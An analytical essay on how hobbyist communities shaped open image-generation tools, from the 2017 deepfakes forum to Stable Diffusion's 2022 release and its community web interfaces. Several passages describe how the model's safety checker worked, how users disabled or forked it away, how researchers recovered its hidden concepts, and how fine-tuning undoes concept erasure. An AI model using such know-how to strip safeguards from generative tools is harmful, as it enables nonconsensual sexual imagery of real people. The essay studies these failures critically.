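# How Early Adopter Communities Shape the Norms and Features of Open Generative AI Tools

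## What users of an open image model can change, and how their influence can be shown

Open generative AI tools are programs for making images or video whose developers publish the trained model, so that anyone with a suitable computer can download, run and alter it. The best-known early example is Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI released in August 2022. Its first heavy users were hobbyists, artists, programmers and people who wanted pornography, and they gathered on forums such as Reddit and later on sites for exchanging models. They wrote interfaces for the model, trained it on new pictures, removed parts they disliked and shared the results. Some of what they made became standard tools for later users. But developers, investors, payment companies and legislators were shaping the same tools at the same time, so it takes some care to tell their effects from the users'.

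### From prompt to picture

A text-to-image model produces a picture that matches a written description, called the prompt. Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it little by little until an image remains. Robin Rombach and colleagues described the design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021).

*What the DAAM* (2022), a study of how Stable Diffusion connects words with regions of a picture, lists the system's three main parts in order of use. First, a text encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers. A denoising network then works on the latent, a small grid of numbers that starts as pure noise. At each step, the network estimates the noise in the grid, and the program subtracts part of that estimate. This cycle usually repeats tens of times. Finally, a decoder expands the cleaned grid into a full-size picture.

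The prompt influences each of these steps. According to *From Noise to Nuance* (2024), a survey of image models, the network's cross-attention layers calculate how strongly each part of the text should affect each region of the emerging image. In "a red car by a lake", the word "red" should affect the car but not the water, though such models often get this wrong.

Training runs the process backwards. The developer takes a captioned picture, compresses it into a latent, and mixes in a known quantity of random noise, ε. The network receives the noisy latent z_t, the step number t (which fixes how much noise there is) and the encoded caption τ(y), and it produces an estimate of the noise, ε_θ. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, θ, so as to make the average of this error small:

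‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y))‖²

Those internal numbers are the weights. Everything the model can draw depends on them, and therefore on the pictures and captions used to train it. *AI-T2I* (2026), a method for preventing the model from mixing up objects and their attributes, still builds on the pipeline.

Working on a small latent instead of millions of pixels also reduced the computation enough for the model to run on a home computer. Rombach and colleagues noted that powerful pixel-based diffusion models often took hundreds of GPU (graphics chip) days to train. A week after Stable Diffusion's release, the programmer Simon Willison reported that the model was about 4.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of a film on DVD.

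### What changes when the weights are public

A hosted service keeps the model's weights on the company's computers. OpenAI ran its image generator DALL-E 2 this way from April 2022. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) lists the controls OpenAI reported: it filtered sexual images out of the training data, blocked explicit prompts and the names of celebrities, checked the finished images, required registration and suspended suspicious accounts. Other researchers got past some of these controls, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone successfully used DALL-E 2 at scale to make sexual images of particular people.

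An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, whatever the licence allows. Users who run it on their own machines need no account, and nobody logs their prompts. They can replace the program that runs the model. They can also train the model further on a smaller, chosen set of images, which changes its weights and produces a fine-tune, and they can share the result. The general model they start from is the base model. A checkpoint is a file that holds a complete model, which can generate images by itself. An adapter is a smaller file that changes what a checkpoint produces and is useless without one; the most common kind is the LoRA. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, counted 232,164 items published between November 2022 and January 2025 on Civitai, the leading site for sharing image models. About 94% were adapters and only about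 4% were checkpoints, so most contributors were adding to a few existing models.

*Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* (Willison, 2022) describes what was in circulation six days after the model's release. People could run a web interface on their own computers, see a demonstration of a Photoshop plug-in, and follow instructions for running the model on Apple's M1 machines. Each of these additions changed how people could use the model without changing its weights.

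Developers also cannot take back a model once they have published its weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two language models from OpenAI. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of the hosted GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the earlier version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. Casper and colleagues add that developers generally cannot monitor how people use an open-weight model. This also limits research on early adopters. Most of the evidence comes from public forums and sharing sites, and people who kept their work private left little trace.

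### Four places for a restriction

Suppose a developer does not want its model to produce nudity or sexual content, which users and platforms usually label NSFW ("not safe for work"). The developer can try to prevent this in four places, and publishing the model affects its control over each one differently.

| Place | Form of the restriction | Who controls it once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
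| Training data | A dataset filter removes unwanted images before training | The developer, for the base model; users, for whatever they train on top of it |
| Weights | Extra training or editing suppresses something the model has learned | The developer at release; afterwards anyone able to fine-tune |
| Output | A safety checker inspects each finished image and blocks forbidden ones | Whoever runs the program |
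| Host or interface | Accounts, prompt filters, rules on what users may upload | The operator of each site or app; on a private machine, the user |

The safety checker is the weakest of these on a user's own computer, because it is a separate program that runs after the model generates an image. Stable Diffusion came with one, and people who downloaded the system could turn it off. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the ease of disabling such external filters as a basic difficulty with open-weight models.

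A restriction inside the weights takes more effort to undo. One current approach is concept erasure, which alters a trained model so that it can no longer draw a given thing. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) describes a method that removes nudity from diffusion models. But anyone who can train the model further can teach it to draw the erased thing again. According to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples has been enough to reverse techniques meant to resist such tampering. Even so, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and that the concern is with highly motivated people.

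Researchers disagree more about training data. Supporters of filtering argue that a model that never learned something is harder to push towards it than one that learned it and then had it suppressed. The Singapore document cites an experiment in which removing text about biological hazards from the training data made a model over ten times more resistant to relearning the subject than the usual later-stage methods did. Casper and colleagues find mixed results overall. The effects of filtering out whole fields of science or engineering seem to last, but those of filtering out simpler tendencies, such as toxic language, do not. These results come largely from language models, and it is not obvious whether nudity is more like a field of knowledge or a simpler tendency.

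Wagner and Cetinic are more doubtful about filtering for image models. Users fine-tune on their own small, mostly undisclosed collections, so cleaning the original dataset has limited effect on what they make. Both positions can be right, because they concern different people. A filter makes more work for whoever first trains the missing material back in, but once that person uploads the result, everyone else only has to download it.

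People are free to run any model at home, but most get their checkpoints and adapters from a few model-sharing sites, which gives those sites more power than that freedom would suggest. Kamachee and colleagues describe these sites, along with the original developers, as the critical bottlenecks in the supply of open models. A site can decide what newcomers find, although it cannot erase copies that people already have.

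### Ideas from research on users and technology

Research on how users shape products is much older than generative AI. Eric von Hippel, a management scholar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, introduced the idea of the lead user in *Lead Users* (1986) and tested it in a later book chapter. *Predicting the Source of Innovation* (von Hippel, 1988) defines lead users as users who have a need months or years before most of the market does, and who stand to gain a good deal from a solution. This expected gain explains why they often build the solution themselves.

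Von Hippel and Glen Urban tested the idea on people who designed printed circuit boards with specialised software. They first established that boards were becoming denser, then looked for users at the front of that trend. Their questionnaire, completed by 136 people, asked among other things whether they had built a design system instead of buying one. Von Hippel and Urban split the respondents into two groups by their answers. In the lead group, 87% used surface mounting, a technique for fitting smaller components, compared with 56% of the others. By the time of *Democratizing Innovation* (2005), von Hippel considered the evidence very strong that users, including individual consumers, often develop and modify products.

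Heavy users of image models easily meet the second half of the definition of a lead user, but the first half is harder to meet. However strong their tastes and however much they build, they are lead users only if other people later want the same things. For example, a hobbyist who works out how to keep one character's face the same across fifty pictures is a lead user if illustrators and advertisers later want to do that too.

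Von Hippel starts from a need that the market will eventually share, while the sociologists of technology Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker start from disagreement about what a product is for. In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), they call a set of people who attach the same meaning to an artefact a relevant social group. In their main case, the bicycle, the young men who rode high-wheelers for sport were one such group and women cyclists were another. Pinch and Bijker also counted the "anti-cyclists", who threw stones and pushed sticks into wheels, because opponents also gave the machine a meaning. By the same reasoning, the groups around an image model include people who never use it, such as women whose faces appear in other people's pictures.

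Closure, in Pinch and Bijker's account, is the point at which the groups concerned no longer see a problem, whether or not anyone has solved it in an engineering sense. Promoters of the air tyre first offered it as a cure for vibration, which sporting cyclists did not regard as a problem, and the public found it ugly. Both groups accepted the tyre as a way to go faster after riders using it began to win races. Stabilisation is gradual. Pinch and Bijker date the "invention" of the safety bicycle to the nineteen years from 1879 to 1898, by the end of which nobody needed to specify the low wheels, the chain drive at the back or the air tyres. Similarly, a feature of an image tool has stabilised when people writing tutorials no longer explain why it is there.

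Users who dislike a decision can leave, or they can stay and press for a change. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses exit and voice in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. Frey and Schneider (2020), in *Effective Voice*, point out that online communities give people plenty of room to express themselves but very little direct control over policy. Users who post a thousand angry comments on a release announcement are using voice, but they may not change the decision.

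Users of open software and open-weight models can fork a project, meaning that they copy the code or the model and develop it separately. Unlike dissatisfied customers who leave a hosted service, they keep the product. This possibility can restrain those who run the original project, because contributors may leave after a bad enough decision. The threat is limited for models because, although published weights let a group alter a base model, few groups of hobbyists have the data and computing power to train a new one from scratch.

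David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, calls a sequence of economic changes path-dependent when events far in the past, including chance ones, can have an important influence on its outcome. His example is the QWERTY keyboard, which grew out of attempts to stop the typebars of an early typewriter from clashing. Touch typing arrived late in the 1880s and was adapted to that layout from the start. Even after better mechanisms had removed the original reason for the layout, offices kept buying QWERTY machines because typists knew them, which gave new typists a reason to learn QWERTY.

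David names three conditions for such lock-in: parts that must fit together, a system that gets cheaper or more useful as more people adopt it, and investments that are hard to reverse. Open image models appear to meet all three. An adapter works only with a compatible checkpoint, and each shared adapter makes its base model more attractive to the next user. The time people spend training files and learning to prompt one model does not fully carry over to another.

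The economist W. Brian Arthur built a simple model of the mechanism, and Puffert's *Path Dependence* works through it with numbers. Some adopters prefer technique A and others prefer B. Each gets a payoff of 10 from their favourite or 8 from the alternative, plus 0.1 for every earlier adoption of the technique they choose. If *a* people have chosen A and *b* people have chosen B, a newcomer who prefers B compares 10 + 0.1*b* with 8 + 0.1*a*, and chooses A once *a* − *b* exceeds 20. From then on everyone picks A. Which technique reaches that lead first depends on who happened to arrive early, which is the formal reason to think early adopters could matter out of proportion to their numbers.

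Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, two economists, disputed how often this produces a bad result. According to Puffert, they argued that people can foresee which option will turn out better and coordinate on it, and that the supplier of a better product can attract early adopters by selling below cost at first. They also cited ergonomic studies that put the advantage of the Dvorak keyboard, QWERTY's main rival, at no more than two to six per cent. Puffert replies that foresight is poor for new and unproven products, as image models were in 2022. The objection still matters to anyone studying these models, since a default may last because people are locked in or because it is good enough.

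### What would count as evidence

A developer's statement that it changed something because of users is the most direct evidence of their influence. But such statements can be self-serving, since a company may credit its community for a decision it made for money. A statement is more credible if it names a specific change and there is evidence that users complained before that change was made.

Users' influence is harder to fake when a feature they built appears in the developer's own software, or in the standard libraries that other programmers rely on, because dated code and release notes can show who had it first. These records may not show who thought of it. LoRA, for instance, began in a research paper, so users could claim credit for spreading and adapting it but not for inventing it. Two groups may also arrive at an obvious feature independently.

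Users also show their preference when they keep an old model, format or habit after a developer tries to replace it. A default that nobody tried to replace is much weaker evidence. The argument of Liebowitz and Margolis applies directly here. Cost may also explain why people stay with an old model, since the new one may not run on the graphics card they own.

Hardware is thus one rival explanation, and its effects can be mistaken for users' taste. The developers' own plans are another. Kamachee and colleagues trace the spread of sexual deepfakes mainly to the choices of a few developers, who trained on web data that contained pornography, released the weights and added safeguards that failed. On that account, users worked with what companies had released. Investors also matter, and Wagner and Cetinic see Stable Diffusion's popularity as marking a shift from community experiments towards investor-funded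 commercial activity. Payment companies can threaten a site's income by refusing to process its transactions. A site may also change its rules because of a legal ban or because it fears one. Wagner and Cetinic note that when Civitai banned models of real people in 2025, its announcement presented the decision mainly as compliance with regulation.

These explanations often apply together, and when all parties wanted the same outcome, the record may never show how much each one explains. If a developer had already planned a feature that users were demanding, the feature's release is weak evidence of their influence. Cases where users disagreed with the developer, the card networks or a legislature are more useful, because the outcome gives some indication of who prevailed.

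## Face-swapping and text-to-image hobbyists before Stable Diffusion, 2017 to mid-2022

Before Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, two groups of hobbyists had spent years turning published research into tools for making images and video. The first swapped faces in videos, mostly to make pornography of women who had not agreed to it. The second, largely artists and programmers, made pictures from written prompts.

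### The deepfakes forum

In late 2017 a Reddit user called "deepfakes" posted videos in which software had put the faces of famous actresses onto pornographic performers. The username became the word for the technique. Timothy Anderson of Stanford University dates the forum r/deepfakes to 2 November 2017, but according to Vice's *Reddit Just Shut Down the Deepfakes Subreddit* (2018), fans founded it after the magazine's reporters noticed the videos that December. The forum had 15,000 members on 25 January 2018, according to The Next Web (2018). By then a second user had packaged the code as a desktop program, so people no longer had to work with the code themselves. The forum had almost 90,000 subscribers when Reddit closed it two weeks later.

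Much of the discussion there was about getting the software to work. In *Studying the Online Deepfake Community*, Timmerman, Mehta and colleagues (2023) sorted 1,256 archived threads by subject. They classed 49.2% as technical help, 17.6% as requests for particular videos and 4.2% as users sharing finished videos. These shares are approximate because the archive is incomplete, and much of the technical help presumably went into making the same kind of video. Members also argued about whether they should be making these videos at all. The 27 threads on ethics averaged 31 comments each, compared with about eight for a technical thread.

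On 7 February 2018, Reddit rewrote its rule on involuntary pornography and closed r/deepfakes, along with older forums for Photoshopped fakes. Vice reported that Discord, Gfycat, Pornhub and Twitter had banned such videos in the previous week. Reddit left open several offshoots that did not allow pornography.

Eight days later, a private website opened to host the banned material, along with a forum for technical questions. From 2020 to August 2021, that forum averaged 724.5 posts a month, about 9.5% of the activity on r/deepfakes at its peak. The ban may therefore have shrunk the community considerably, although the comparison leaves out any activity that moved to private chat groups. Timmerman and colleagues still regard the ban as a cautionary tale. Reddit had removed the technical advice together with the pornography, and the new site offered both, so people who only wanted help with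 an error message now had a reason to visit a site that existed for abuse.

### How the software swapped a face

The programs relied on an autoencoder, a neural network in two halves. An encoder compresses a picture into a short list of numbers, and a decoder rebuilds the picture from that list. A face-swapping program uses one encoder, E, for both people and a separate decoder for each, D_A and D_B. Training reduces the difference between each original face and its reconstruction:

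x_A and D_A(E(x_A)); x_B and D_B(E(x_B))

Because the encoder has to serve both people, its numbers come to describe what their faces share, such as expression and the angle of the head. Each decoder learns to supply one person's features. To make the swap, the program encodes a frame showing person B and passes the result to the decoder for person A:

D_A(E(x_B))

The output is A's face with B's expression. Petrov, Gao and colleagues (2020) explain in *DeepFaceLab* that the shared encoder removes the need for pictures of the two people making the same expression. They add that this simple design carries over too little of the original lighting, and they describe a second design intended to correct that. Each model handles one pair of people and needs an existing video to alter, whereas the real-person models that users later built for Stable Diffusion could put a likeness into an invented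 scene.

### One code base, two sets of rules

The code remained available after the forum closed because other programmers had copied it to the code-sharing site GitHub. IEEE Spectrum's *World's First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web* reports that a 2019 audit by the detection company Deeptrace traced most amateur deepfakes to code in eight GitHub projects, all of them versions of what the user "deepfakes" had written. Together, the two most popular projects had more than 25,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes. Deeptrace also found that 96% of the deepfake videos online were pornographic and that every pornographic one showed a woman.

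Faceswap was one of the public projects. Its developers wrote in the introduction to their code that it was not for creating porn, for changing faces without consent or with the intention of hiding the change, or for any illicit, unethical or questionable purpose. They listed experiments with AI, social and political commentary, and films as proper uses, and promised zero tolerance of anyone who broke the rules. Another copy of the introduction uses the vaguer term "inappropriate content" instead of "porn".

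The developers could enforce these rules only in places they ran. *A manifesto for the ethical use of deepfakes*, a passage in a technical book from Packt, restates the rules almost word for word and concedes that people had already used Faceswap unethically.

DeepFaceLab, whose developers opened its code in 2018, became the more influential project. Petrov and colleagues defended it as public education, arguing that people who know how a convincing fake is made can better recognise one, and that researchers need good fakes to train detectors. But in 2022 Vice's *It Takes 2 Clicks to Get From ‘Deep Tom Cruise’* found that the project's GitHub page sent users to the abuse site's forum for its main guide. "How people use that tool is not our responsibility," the developer Nikolay Chervoniy told the magazine. That link probably reached many beginners, since in Timmerman and colleagues' sample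 of thirty YouTube tutorials on deepfakes, videos referring to DeepFaceLab or its live-video companion had 86.6% of the views.

Neither group of developers could control what people did with downloaded copies of its code, but one pledged to discourage abuse, while the other directed newcomers to a site built around abuse. Developers evidently still had some choice about whether to discourage abuse after giving the code away.

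DeepFaceLab's users also give some support to von Hippel's idea of the lead user. Disney hired a hobbyist known as Shamook after his reworking of a scene from *The Mandalorian* went viral, and Vice linked the software to a Kendrick Lamar music video and a web series by the creators of *South Park*. Film companies already knew of the need and had long been able to replace faces at great expense, but the hobbyists showed that a few people with home computers could do it too.

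### What contributors thought they could prevent

In *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*, Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022) interviewed eleven people involved in an open-source deepfake project, which they do not name. The interviewees, all men and mostly from the United States and Europe, included developers, testers, moderators, and hobbyist and professional users. The researchers chose the project because it was unusually willing to discuss ethics, so their findings describe a relatively scrupulous community and may make the field as a whole look better than it was.

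Contributors often brought up the licence first when discussing harmful use. The project used the GNU General Public License, which lets anyone run, copy and change the code but requires anyone who distributes a modified version to pass on the same freedoms. Free software advocates call the right to run a program for any purpose "Freedom 0". Project leaders took it to mean that they could do nothing about harmful use, and a moderator said that giving up open-source status would "kill the project". Widder and colleagues note that one leader who lamented this lack of control had helped choose the licence. By the time of the interviews, changing the licence would have required the consent of many past contributors, some of them anonymous.

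The leaders had considered building in a filter against pornographic images, or a watermark to identify the results as fake. Many contributors saw no point, since anyone able to read the code could remove either one. One leader feared that users would all move to a fork with no filter, ethical rules or moderators. Another participant disagreed, saying that people who want pornography tend to care about the result and not how the software works, so a restriction would stop everyone except very good programmers. Widder and colleagues lean towards his view, because a tool's design makes some uses easier than others even when it prevents none. The leader's fear is still plausible, because one person could remove the filter and share that copy with everyone else. The project never tried a filter, so the interviews don't show which view is right.

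Contributors also believed that the technology would spread whatever they did. "This genie's out of the bottle," one said. A leader who thought that someone had probably used the software to try to influence an election said that the person would otherwise have found another program. He may have been right about that case, but the developers of every rival program could offer the same excuse, and their combined work made the alternatives so easy to find. Several participants compared the software to Photoshop, or to paint and canvas, and said that only the user was to blame for a harmful image.

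In practice, the leaders discouraged unethical uses mainly by refusing to help with them. They published a statement against such uses and threatened to immediately ban anyone who discussed NSFW content on their chat server. This hindered people who needed advice, but not those who kept quiet. One leader admitted that crash reports sometimes revealed pornographic use, and that he tried not to look too closely because the reports helped him fix the program.

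The community wrote these rules itself, partly out of its contributors' own morals and partly because large platforms had given it a strong reason to. Google had removed the project from its search results, GitHub had put it behind a login page, and Discord had banned some of its members. A leader told the interviewers that the public statements were a response to being delisted and blocked. He also adopted a code of conduct, which GitHub required before it would remove the login page.

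### Pictures from words in shared notebooks

Hobbyists were steering image generators before they could do it with text. Visitors to Ganbreeder, a website that Joel Simon launched in November 2018, chose "parent" images and mixed their traits. Text control became possible in early 2021, when OpenAI showed the first version of DALL-E. The company kept the model private but published one component, called CLIP.

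OpenAI's CLIP measures how well an image matches a description, but it cannot generate images itself. OpenAI trained it on a very large collection of pictures and accompanying text from the internet. As Wagner and Cetinic recount, open-source enthusiasts who wanted their own DALL-E combined CLIP with image generators that other researchers had already published. Among the best-known results were VQGAN + CLIP and CLIP-guided diffusion, both associated with the artist and programmer Katherine Crowson.

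VQGAN + CLIP works as a feedback loop. The generator, G, turns a grid of numbers, z, into an image. CLIP converts the image and the prompt, p, into two lists of numbers and compares them. The program then looks for changes to z that raise the score:

similarity(CLIP_image(G(z)), CLIP_text(p))

It makes a small change in that direction, generates the image again and repeats the process, often hundreds of times. The Old Models Foundation, which keeps early image generators working, describes the results as intricate and painterly. CLIP-guided diffusion uses the same kind of score to nudge the picture while a diffusion model removes the noise.

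The hobbyists needed only the published weights of two existing models and some code to connect them. They usually shared that code as a notebook, a document containing blocks of code that readers can run in a web browser on somebody else's hardware. Users could change the prompt or a setting and run it again, or save a copy and alter the method. Disco Diffusion, a community notebook that began in October 2021, combined diffusion models with CLIP. These early communities traded their programs on social media and Discord. Wagner and Cetinic, drawing on work by Jonas Oppenlaender, describe them as collaborative and mainly interested in art.

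Users soon found that adding words that described nothing in the picture helped. The most famous example was "trending on artstation", after a website where professional illustrators show their portfolios. Oppenlaender calls such additions prompt modifiers. This one probably worked because CLIP had learned to associate the site's name with polished digital painting, so pictures in that style scored higher. These phrases were easy to pass on because anyone who saw an attractive image posted with its prompt could paste the ending into their own. People could do this without testing whether the phrase had any effect, so its popularity is poor evidence that it worked. Some of this knowledge remained useful after August 2022 because the first Stable Diffusion models used CLIP's text encoder to process prompts.

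### Habits that carried over

Before there were communities of face-swappers or notebook artists, people in open-source software commonly shared their work freely, credited tinkerers by name and believed that users were responsible for what they made. Stable Diffusion's users later did the same, but this does not prove that they learned it from either group.

Of the norms that carried over to Stable Diffusion, model sharing is the easiest to trace. VQGAN came from CompVis, the university group that later helped create Stable Diffusion. By April 2022 CompVis had also published an earlier latent diffusion model, so hobbyists were used to building on the group's released weights. Some later models were not shared, however. The independent developers of DALL-E Mini released their models openly in 2021 and 2022, but the Old Models Foundation lists the current models of its successor, Craiyon,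 as proprietary.

Credit often went to individuals, even anonymous ones. The Faceswap developers named their GitHub account "deepfakes" partly to recognise the original author, and offered to hand it over if he wanted it. By 2022 a spokesperson for Metaphysic, a company co-founded by the maker of a popular series of fake Tom Cruise videos, was calling crediting software "industry standard". However, the Tom Cruise videos credited DeepFaceLab with a link, and DeepFaceLab's page linked to the abuse site.

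The evidence that developers held users responsible comes almost entirely from the face-swapping projects. Notebook artists had less reason to argue about responsibility, since few people would have mistaken their painterly scenes for photographs of a real person.

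## Stable Diffusion's release, its optional filter and the first forks, August to October 2022

Stability AI, a London start-up led by the former hedge-fund manager Emad Mostaque, paid for Stable Diffusion but did not design it. Its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* credits two researchers with leading the work: Patrick Esser of Runway, which makes AI video tools, and Robin Rombach of Ludwig Maximilian University (LMU) in Munich. They had accepted Stability AI's offer of a supercomputer, according to PetaPixel's *‘So Many Things Don’t Add Up’* (2023). In October 2022, Mostaque told users that training had taken 150,000 hours of chip time at $4 an hour, or about $600,000 (imaginAIry's *Q&A with Emad Mostaque*, an edited transcript). Within two months of the release, Stability AI and Runway were arguing over who could publish the next version.

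### Twelve days between the research release and the public one

Early users had some influence on Stable Diffusion before most people could try it. Its alpha testers had rated pictures for beauty, and LAION, a German non-profit that compiles image collections, built on those ratings to select attractive pictures from a set of about five billion. That selection became the core of the training data. The look of the model's images therefore partly reflects the taste of a small group of enthusiasts, although a program based on CLIP sorted the pictures and it is hard to say how much the testers' taste affected the result. By the launch announcement of 10 August 2022, more than 10,000 beta testers were making 1.7 million images a day.

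The announcement opened the model only to researchers, who could apply for the weights on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models. The weights leaked within about a week. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314*, dated 17 August, covers reports that the model had appeared on the anonymous forum 4chan, where users made pornographic deepfakes of celebrities with it. Mostaque later confirmed that the academic release had leaked.

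These first copies seem to have circulated before the model had a safety checker. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) found in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* that the developers added one to the program only three days before the public release. The file history of the model's Hugging Face page, CompVis' *stable-diffusion-v1-4* (2022), shows that the checker's weights were added on 20 August.

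Anyone could download the model from 22 August. "They released the whole thing," Willison wrote a week later, comparing it with DALL-E. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* announced a licence with ethical conditions and an "AI-based Safety Classifier included by default". The company said the classifier's parameters "can be readily adjusted" and asked the community for ways to improve it.

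Stability AI described the classifier as a way to remove images that "may not be desired by the model user". A filter meant to spare users unwanted images can reasonably be optional, but this description omits people whose faces users put into pornographic pictures. The company did ask people to use the model ethically and legally, and told them the responsibility was theirs.

Two days after the release, Reddit closed three forums for NSFW Stable Diffusion images. The notice on at least one cited the site's rules against non-consensual intimate media, and users had apparently been posting fake nudes of actresses. Reddit already had such a rule because it had rewritten its policy when it closed r/deepfakes in 2018. The bans limited where people could post the images but didn't affect the software that made them. At least one of the groups carried on elsewhere and, according to *新闻* ("News"),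 a Chinese-language log of developments among Stable Diffusion users, planned to start raising money in December to train models for NSFW images.

### How the safety checker worked

The checker used CLIP to turn each finished picture into a list of numbers, *v*. The developers had already used CLIP to turn 17 forbidden concepts into similar lists, *c*₁ to *c*₁₇. The checker calculated the cosine similarity between the picture and each concept, a measure of how nearly two lists point in the same direction. Each concept had its own threshold, *t*. The checker blocked the picture if, for any concept *i*,

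cos(*v*, *c*ᵢ) − *t*ᵢ + *a* > 0

The adjustment *a* was normally zero. Before making these comparisons, the checker compared the picture with three additional "special care" concepts. If the picture was close to any of them, *a* rose to 0.01, so a slightly weaker match with one of the 17 was enough to block it. When a picture was blocked, the user received a black image and a suggestion to try again. *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter* (Boykis, 2022) reproduces the code, including a comment that a higher *a* makes the filter stronger but also blocks more harmless pictures.

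The developers published the 17 lists of numbers but not the phrases behind them. In *Add safety module functionality to readme*, a proposed addition to the model's documentation, natolambert wrote that the concepts were "intentionally hidden" to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer. But by October, Rando and colleagues had compared the lists with a large vocabulary of likely words and recovered 15 of the concepts exactly, with near-perfect matches for the other two. LAION turned out to have a plain-text list of the concepts in a public repository, but nobody had linked to it from the model.

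All 17 concepts were sexual, and the three "special care" concepts described children. The checker therefore did not screen for violence, gore or realistic pictures of real people. It also missed some of the sexual images it was meant to catch. When Rando and colleagues reported their findings, the developers conceded that the filter was far from perfect and said they had hidden the concepts to spare users from explicit language. Rando and colleagues thought this reason fair but insufficient, because programmers who built the checker into their own products could not tell what they still had to block themselves.

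The filter also blocked harmless pictures. When Rando and colleagues asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, it rejected 8 of 15 attempts, none of them explicit. It rejected none when they substituted Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". The likely reason is that CLIP had learned to place pictures of Trump near the forbidden concepts. An artist, Hannu Töyrylä, found that some abstract images also triggered the filter, and Boykis got a black square when trying to make a picture of dolphins. One very small trial and some chance finds cannot establish an overall error rate, but they show that users could lose an innocent picture without being told why.

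### Running the model without the checker

Popular forks left the filter out or turned it off by default. Boykis described two ways of using Stable Diffusion in November 2022. People could download a model without a filter and run it themselves, or use Hugging Face's programming library, which included one. For many users, therefore, the developer of their program had already decided whether to remove the filter.

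Besides false alarms, users complained about the memory and time the checker used. The memory complaint had some basis, because an extra gigabyte could keep the program from running on smaller graphics cards. CompVis lists the checker's file at 1.22 gigabytes, compared with about 4.2 for the model itself, and home cards of the time typically had 6 to 12 gigabytes of memory. The complaint about time was weaker, because the checker inspects each picture once, whereas the denoising network runs tens of times to make it. Boykis found the check "amazingly fast".

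In October 2022, users objected at length to censorship on principle in *Legal issue(s)*, a discussion that julien-c of Hugging Face opened about version 1.5 of the model. One participant wrote that most people outside the "puritanical USA" would turn the filter off anyway. This user thought that those who abused the model were a minority and that the authorities should prosecute them instead of restricting everyone, including artists who draw nudes. Another user asked whether Adobe should have to build a deepfake detector into Photoshop.

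Another participant answered that Photoshop was "already censored" because it doesn't let users edit pictures of banknotes. A further reply suggested that most open-source image editors have no such block. The comparison with Photoshop doesn't settle the matter, partly because Adobe can keep an unpopular restriction in its program. Its customers cannot publish a version without the restriction, while anyone who objected to Stable Diffusion's filter could publish a version without it.

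Some users in the discussion wanted the checker removed, but one praised the existing arrangement, in which the model could draw anything, the checker screened the results, and individuals and web services could decide whether to keep it on. This user worried much more about developers removing nudity from the training data, which might make the model worse at drawing people in general.

Critics of the checker wanted it improved. Rando and colleagues judged it unsuitable for any product that needed a high standard of safety. They called for open documentation and a public list of known failures, and thought that careful selection of the training data would probably prevent much more misuse than any filter on the output. False alarms do not justify removing a filter outright, since the developers could have corrected the thresholds. A default can matter even when it is easy to change, as a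 contributor to face-swapping software had argued in an interview with Widder and colleagues. Forks without the checker spared less skilled users the effort of removing it.

Stability AI had invited the community to improve the classifier, but there is little sign that the community did. *DiffGuard* (2024), which proposes a replacement, describes the same 17-concept checker as still the only open-source option made for diffusion models, with no official documentation of what it blocks. Users were quick to build things they wanted for themselves, but few stood to gain much from a better filter, whereas von Hippel's lead users gain substantially from what they build.

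### From many forks to one interface

In the first weeks, most people who ran the model at home used a fork of the original code. Rickard, in *Automatic1111 and AI Aggregators*, recalls a series of these forks, some of which added support for the graphics chips in Macs while others reduced the memory the model needed. Many copied improvements from each other, and their developers raced to be the first to combine them. Stability AI had said on 22 August that the model would need 6.9 gigabytes of video memory, and that versions for Apple and AMD chips would follow. Within six days, users were circulating instructions for Apple's M1 machines. They delivered this feature early, but the company had already planned it.

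Volunteers also made the model easier to use by writing guides, collecting prompts and building graphical interfaces. *How Open Source is eating AI*, a Latent Space overview from that autumn, described the official instructions as hard for beginners to follow. By October, according to Latent Space, the leading community interface was the Stable Diffusion web UI by a programmer known as AUTOMATIC1111. It ran on the user's own computer and opened in a web browser.

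Rickard compares AUTOMATIC1111's interface with two popular rivals. Rickard found the first, a desktop application called DiffusionBee, clunky and slow to gain new features. The second also ran in a browser, and its programmer, cmdr2, worked on it just as hard. But cmdr2 had decided early on not to use Gradio, a toolkit for adding sliders, menus and buttons with very little code. AUTOMATIC1111 did use Gradio. The resulting page looked like a control panel, but a new feature could usually be added as one more control, without redesigning the page.

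This plausibly explains why new features arrived there first, though Rickard is not certain and also suggests network effects and the preferences of people making YouTube tutorials. These explanations support each other, because once the interface had a small lead, a tutorial for it would reach more viewers than one for a rival, and a programmer with a new technique would find more people there to try it. In Arthur's model, such a lead can become permanent. The web UI's early lead may have come from its convenience for programmers, although beginners had to deal with a crowded screen.

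The Chinese log, which includes advice to download the latest code every day, shows how quickly the web UI changed. According to its 10 October entry, a new version could run on a graphics card with only 4 gigabytes of memory, well below the figure Stability AI had given seven weeks earlier. A day later, users could train hypernetworks, an early kind of adapter. By 23 October the web UI had a Russian translation and a way for other programs to send it pictures to alter. The fast pace also brought a security risk. The 14 October entry contains a warning about a flaw that could let outsiders run their own code on a user's machine, with advice to install the corrected version and set a password.

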